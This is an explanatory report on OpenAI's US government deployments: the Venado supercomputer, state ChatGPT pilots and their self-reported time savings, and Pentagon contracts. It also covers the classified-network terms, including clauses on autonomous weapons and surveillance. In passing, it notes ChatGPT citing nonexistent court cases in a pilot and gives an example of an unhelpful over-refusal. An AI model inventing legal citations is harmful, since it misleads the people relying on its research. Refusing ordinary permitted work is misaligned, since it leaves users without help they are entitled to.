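Millon also dated the deployment to early 2025, months before the government confirmed it. He may have meant the January agreement, or an installation that came before Venado's move to the classified network. OpenAI has released several generations of models since o3, and it is not publicly known which one Venado runs now.

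### How many scientists, and with what results?

OpenAI wrote in its January announcement that the national laboratories "host approximately 15,000 scientists". That figure describes the scientific workforce of all the laboratories, while the agreement covered one computer, Venado, shared by three of them. CDO Magazine's *OpenAI to Partner with US National Laboratories on Scientific Research* (2025) misread the figure as the number of scientists who would get access to OpenAI's best models. Venado is now on a classified network, so its users also need security clearances. The number who can use the model on Venado is probably far below 15,000, and neither OpenAI nor the government has published it.

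According to OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*, about 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories tried its models, including o3-mini, at a one-day event on 28 February 2025. They entered more than 20,000 prompts, or about 13 each. OpenAI listed the subjects they explored, such as weather prediction and nuclear forensics, but did not report what they found.

Los Alamos said in January 2025 that the national laboratories were using OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications", including the design of new materials and quantum algorithms. It repeated the phrase in August, so the two announcements don't show whether use grew in between. Both came before any reported work on the classified system.

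The most specific result reported in 2026 came from OpenAI, which said in September that Lawrence Livermore had used ChatGPT to speed up the development of a preliminary model for fusion research, doing in hours what could have taken months. The "months" figure is an estimate, and OpenAI cited no publication from the laboratory that would let outsiders check the model's quality. OpenAI credited ChatGPT and did not mention Venado.

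Discussing Venado in 2026, Millon said that Los Alamos could now run OpenAI's models on some of the country's most sensitive data and do work that it previously could not do "at scale". He gave no example, possibly because of secrecy, so the public has little evidence of what the most ambitious of the five collaborations has achieved.

### Customers missing from the list

The launch post did not mention the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which was the first federal customer for ChatGPT Enterprise but had mostly closed by then. USAID had wanted to reduce administrative work, much like the Air Force Research Laboratory. The post also left out the National Gallery of Art, another early customer.

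The five collaborations were all federal, so the list also left out state customers, though the launch post separately mentioned a pilot in Pennsylvania. Minnesota's translation office was using ChatGPT Team, a version for smaller groups, to translate material for residents who speak other languages. OpenAI said this made translations faster and more accurate and significantly cut costs, but it published no figures. State use has since become much larger. Massachusetts is giving ChatGPT Enterprise to nearly 40,000 employees, Millon told MeriTalk in 2026.

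### Comparing the five

The known licence orders were small compared with the Pentagon pilot's $200 million ceiling. Even if the Treasury had bought everything its 2025 order allowed, it would have spent less than 2 percent of that amount. OpenAI and the laboratories have not published a price for the Venado installation.

The Treasury's department-wide service is probably open to far more people than Venado. But Venado is the only one of the five known to involve classified data, and the only one for which OpenAI is known to have put a model on the government's own hardware.

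## How did OpenAI present its aims, and does the record support it?

OpenAI presented the program mainly as a way to relieve public servants of paperwork. In the launch post, it said its tools would help them "cut down on the red tape and paperwork" and spend more of the day serving the public. Ten days later, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, made a similar case for the armed forces. According to Washington Technology's *AI companies see openings to improve federal, defense operations* (2025), she told a defense conference that AI could remove the parts people dislike from gruelling jobs, such as a cybersecurity analyst's. She also argued that service members themselves would come up with the best military uses, but only once they had the tools.

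OpenAI also presented national strength as an aim. When it announced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, it called government use of AI crucial to America's global leadership and said it wanted the technology to reflect democratic values. The message had changed little by September 2026, when GSA announced its new agreement with OpenAI and quoted the company again promising efficiency, stronger cybersecurity and better services.

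Most of what OpenAI said about its aims is too general to check, and the company earns money when agencies believe it. But OpenAI also made two specific claims in its launch post, about how much time Pennsylvania's employees had saved and what work the Pentagon had ordered.

### How much time did Pennsylvania's employees save?

OpenAI wrote in the launch post that state employees in a Pennsylvania pilot had cut the time they spent on routine tasks by about 105 minutes a day. In January it had given the same figure but added "on the days they used it". The launch post left out those words, so a reader could easily take the saving to apply to every working day.

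The figure was also out of date. Three months before the launch, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) put the saving at 95 minutes.

The pilot ran for a year and gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 volunteers from 14 agencies. The state surveyed them every two weeks for about eight weeks and again at the end, and 136 volunteers gave feedback. The 95-minute figure is the average of participants' own estimates in the exit survey, and nobody timed their work.

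Such estimates can easily be too high. People have to guess how long a task would have taken without ChatGPT, and volunteers are probably more enthusiastic about a new tool than their colleagues. The state warned that its sample was unrepresentative and that people who had stopped using ChatGPT might have ignored the surveys. Participants also reported spending 35 minutes a day using it. The state did not say whether they had already subtracted those minutes from the time saved, and if they had not, the net saving was 60 minutes a day.

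The missing qualifier matters because 48 percent of participants were "sporadic" users, who used ChatGPT only as needed. An employee who saves 95 minutes on each day of use, but uses ChatGPT only two working days in five, would save 190 minutes a week. That averages 38 minutes per working day, little more than a third of the figure in the launch post. The state did not publish how many days a week people used the tool, so the two days are only an illustration.

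Some of the savings were probably real. One team used ChatGPT to help condense 93 technology policies for contractors into 34. Other participants found it unsuitable for their work. When one used it for legal research, it kept citing cases that did not exist or did not contain the law in question. On average, people used ChatGPT for half as many tasks as they had expected.

The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer ran a smaller pilot from March to June 2025. In its report, *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), 36 employees estimated they saved 30 to 60 minutes or more a day, generally less than Pennsylvania's average. This sample was also unrepresentative. In both states, about 85 percent of participants liked using ChatGPT.

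The second pilot, in North Carolina, is weaker confirmation than it appears. North Carolina modelled its study on Pennsylvania's and thanked OpenAI as a partner, and both reports contain an identical sentence of praise from a participant, which may have been left over from a template. North Carolina's most useful result was the millions of dollars in unclaimed property that its treasurer, Brad Briner, said the pilot had identified. Auditors could check that claim, whereas they could not check time savings that participants reported from memory. However, the department published neither an exact sum nor a comparison with manual searches.

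A controlled study would give ChatGPT to a random half of the volunteers and make the other half wait. Both groups would be equally keen, so researchers could attribute a difference between them to the tool. They could time the work, including the correction of mistakes, and have reviewers grade it without knowing who had used AI. They would also need to find out what employees did with the time they saved on drafting, because it improves public services only if people get a faster or better answer from the state.

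### Two descriptions of one Pentagon contract

In the launch post, OpenAI said its pilot with the CDAO would help the Pentagon "transform its administrative operations". Its examples were health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchases, and cyber defense. The award notice in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) described prototypes for national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's post described the enterprise work, meaning the running of the organisation, but left out warfighting.

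Both descriptions could be accurate, because the applications were "yet to be determined", according to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. A year earlier, the CDAO had listed enterprise and warfighting uses for another AI effort. The enterprise list included health care records, procurement and cybersecurity, which match OpenAI's examples. The warfighting list included operational planning, intelligence, weapons development and autonomous systems.

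OpenAI was more forthcoming with reporters than in its post. The spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the pilot would explore where OpenAI's tools could "improve military operations" and could lead to a production contract. A CDAO official said the company would prototype "agentic workflows", which Breaking Defense described as semi-autonomous AI agents, similar to virtual assistants, that complete mundane tasks. But the official also said the Pentagon needed them to increase the force's "lethality" as well as its efficiency. An agent that gathers records for a supply order can work in much the same way as one that gathers intelligence for an attack.

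OpenAI said that every use had to follow its usage policies, which barred "the development or use of weapons". Until 2024, those policies also prohibited all "military and warfare" uses, but OpenAI removed that clause and kept the weapons ban, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. The remaining ban still allowed some combat-related work. In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to integrate its technology with Anduril's anti-drone systems, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*.

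Contract documents that emerged in September 2026 show that the pilot covered more than administrative work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had each agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon hoped the collaboration would refine the companies' models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

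Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the documents showed engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing. Her claim goes further than the quoted passages, which are general, and the government had heavily redacted many of the documents. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, replied that the company's tools support legitimate national security work, including cyber defense, and block uses that fall outside its published limits. The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

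### What the Pentagon paid for

When the Pentagon awarded the contract, it obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998, about 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling. The contract was a prototype "other transaction agreement". Agencies often use these agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, to try a technology before buying it in quantity. The Pentagon expected the work to finish in July 2026.

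HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement record last modified on 31 March 2026, shows that the contract's end date had moved to 15 June 2027 and that the obligated total was still about $2 million. Later versions of the contract added items for OpenAI to deliver, but the government redacted the descriptions. There appears to be no public account of which prototypes OpenAI had delivered by July 2026, or of any spending after March.

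Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that contracts of this type are hard to follow because they do not appear on USAspending, the government's main public spending site, and the database that does hold them now requires a login. Poulson found that the military's Cyber Command had committed more money to OpenAI than the CDAO had, with almost no publicity. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows $3.5 million obligated in October 2025 for a year of "AI platform training".

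The launch post had also promised tools that were "safe, and secure". DefenseScoop later reported that the CDAO did not fully disclose whether or how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards. According to the AI Now Institute, where she now works, former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf said that testing normally takes much longer than these awards had allowed. A prototype project is itself partly a test, which answers some of that concern for office work, but less so for classified military networks, for which OpenAI agreed to supply its models just eight months after the pilot began.

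### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

OpenAI's work on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, fits the launch message best. The platform serves about three million military and civilian staff. OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for it in February 2026, listing tasks such as summarising policy, drafting procurement documents and preparing compliance checklists. In June the company expected a debut in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*), but ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August, cleared for IL5 data. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that it would support document-heavy unclassified work, including planning, logistics and administration.

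Yet OpenAI had not limited the product to paperwork. In February it said that the models supported "all lawful uses". The Pentagon was then in a dispute over similar wording with Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February, as that dispute came to a head, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", or layers of technical controls, according to Fortune (2026). A few hours later he announced an agreement covering classified networks. He later called the deal "definitely rushed".

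OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set three "red lines" that barred the Pentagon from using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language OpenAI published was more conditional. It allowed "all lawful purposes", and its clause on autonomous weapons prohibited the system from independently directing them only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control".

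OpenAI replied that it had other protections besides that sentence. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of the safety stack, involve its own security-cleared staff, and be able to end the contract after a violation. It also said the contract referred to current laws and policies, so it would not permit more if they were later loosened. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the device itself, which the contract did not cover. That argument is good for weapons that must work without a connection, but weaker for connected weapons that take instructions from a model elsewhere.

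In March, The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only "snippets" of the contract, so the public had to trust the company and the Pentagon. After wider criticism, OpenAI announced extra wording against deliberate domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) treated this as a revision of the June 2025 contract. If so, OpenAI gained access to classified networks through the pilot it had introduced as administrative.

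An amendment dated 27 February that The Intercept obtained let OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. It also had a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents released for Google and xAI contained no such section. This difference fits OpenAI's claim to have negotiated unusually strong safeguards, but the comparison is incomplete because The Intercept was still waiting for Google's and xAI's classified-network contracts.

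Congress also had trouble seeing the terms. By May, the Pentagon had classified-network agreements with eight companies. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for all eight contracts and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She argued that a lawful-use standard leaves room for serious abuse because the Pentagon buys data about Americans and no law bans lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI's March wording addresses her point about purchased data, but her point about weapons still applies to the contract language the company published.

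### Did the Pentagon ask for fewer refusals?

One of the released documents contained a clause requesting a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely turn down a military request. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the clause appeared in a contract version labelled P00003. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to P00003.

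OpenAI and the Pentagon said the released text was an earlier draft. Evans said the company had rejected the clause and the Pentagon had removed it before signing. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

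The signed page does not settle the matter, since a draft and a final text could both carry the label P00003. Publishing the final clause would settle it. The documents show that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, which neither side denied. A model that refuses less could still have safeguards, and some refusals are plainly unhelpful, such as declining to summarise a manual because it mentions explosives. But a general demand for few refusals would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise that its safety stack would block forbidden uses.

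### From a weapons ban to human judgment

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published principles for its national security and law enforcement work, including its existing Pentagon contracts. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes listening sessions with staff and help from David Kris, an outside national security expert.

The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, evading legal oversight, and using force without "appropriate human judgment", but they do not prohibit offensive operations or help with choosing targets. OpenAI wrote that a person does not have to approve every action a system takes, as long as people decide what type of target it may engage, where and for how long. Systems that automate much of the targeting process would get "heightened scrutiny".

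OpenAI told reporters that its policies barred weapons work. Thirteen months later, it explained the conditions under which AI might help select targets. It acknowledged an "evolution" in its approach and attributed it to changes in AI, safeguards and global threats. It also said the February red lines were consistent with the new principles. That is true only if a weapon operating within limits set by people does not count as autonomous, because the February red line against directing autonomous weapons made no exception for human authorization.

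OpenAI mainly argues that elected governments should decide how to use force, and that democracies would be worse off if only their adversaries had advanced AI. It also thinks a rule separating offensive from defensive uses would not work, since the same capability can serve both. It supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but until such laws exist, it has to judge hard cases itself. It plans to build a "case law" of past decisions and share it within the company, so outsiders may not learn how OpenAI applies its published principles.

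In August, OpenAI offered the public bodies that oversee national security agencies $5 million in training, technical support and product credits over the following year (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). It also planned tools that would let authorised reviewers examine what an AI system had received and produced before an official made a decision. OpenAI said that it should not itself oversee the government, and that the reviewers would control the evidence and findings.

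The offer partly meets a criticism Khlaaf made to The Intercept the following month. She said AI companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and she wanted independent assessment. Better-equipped reviewers could provide some of that, although those who accept the credits would depend on OpenAI's products for part of their work. The company said the tools would work with other suppliers' models "where feasible". Only authorised officials would see the findings, and the initiative does not include publishing the contracts Warren had requested.
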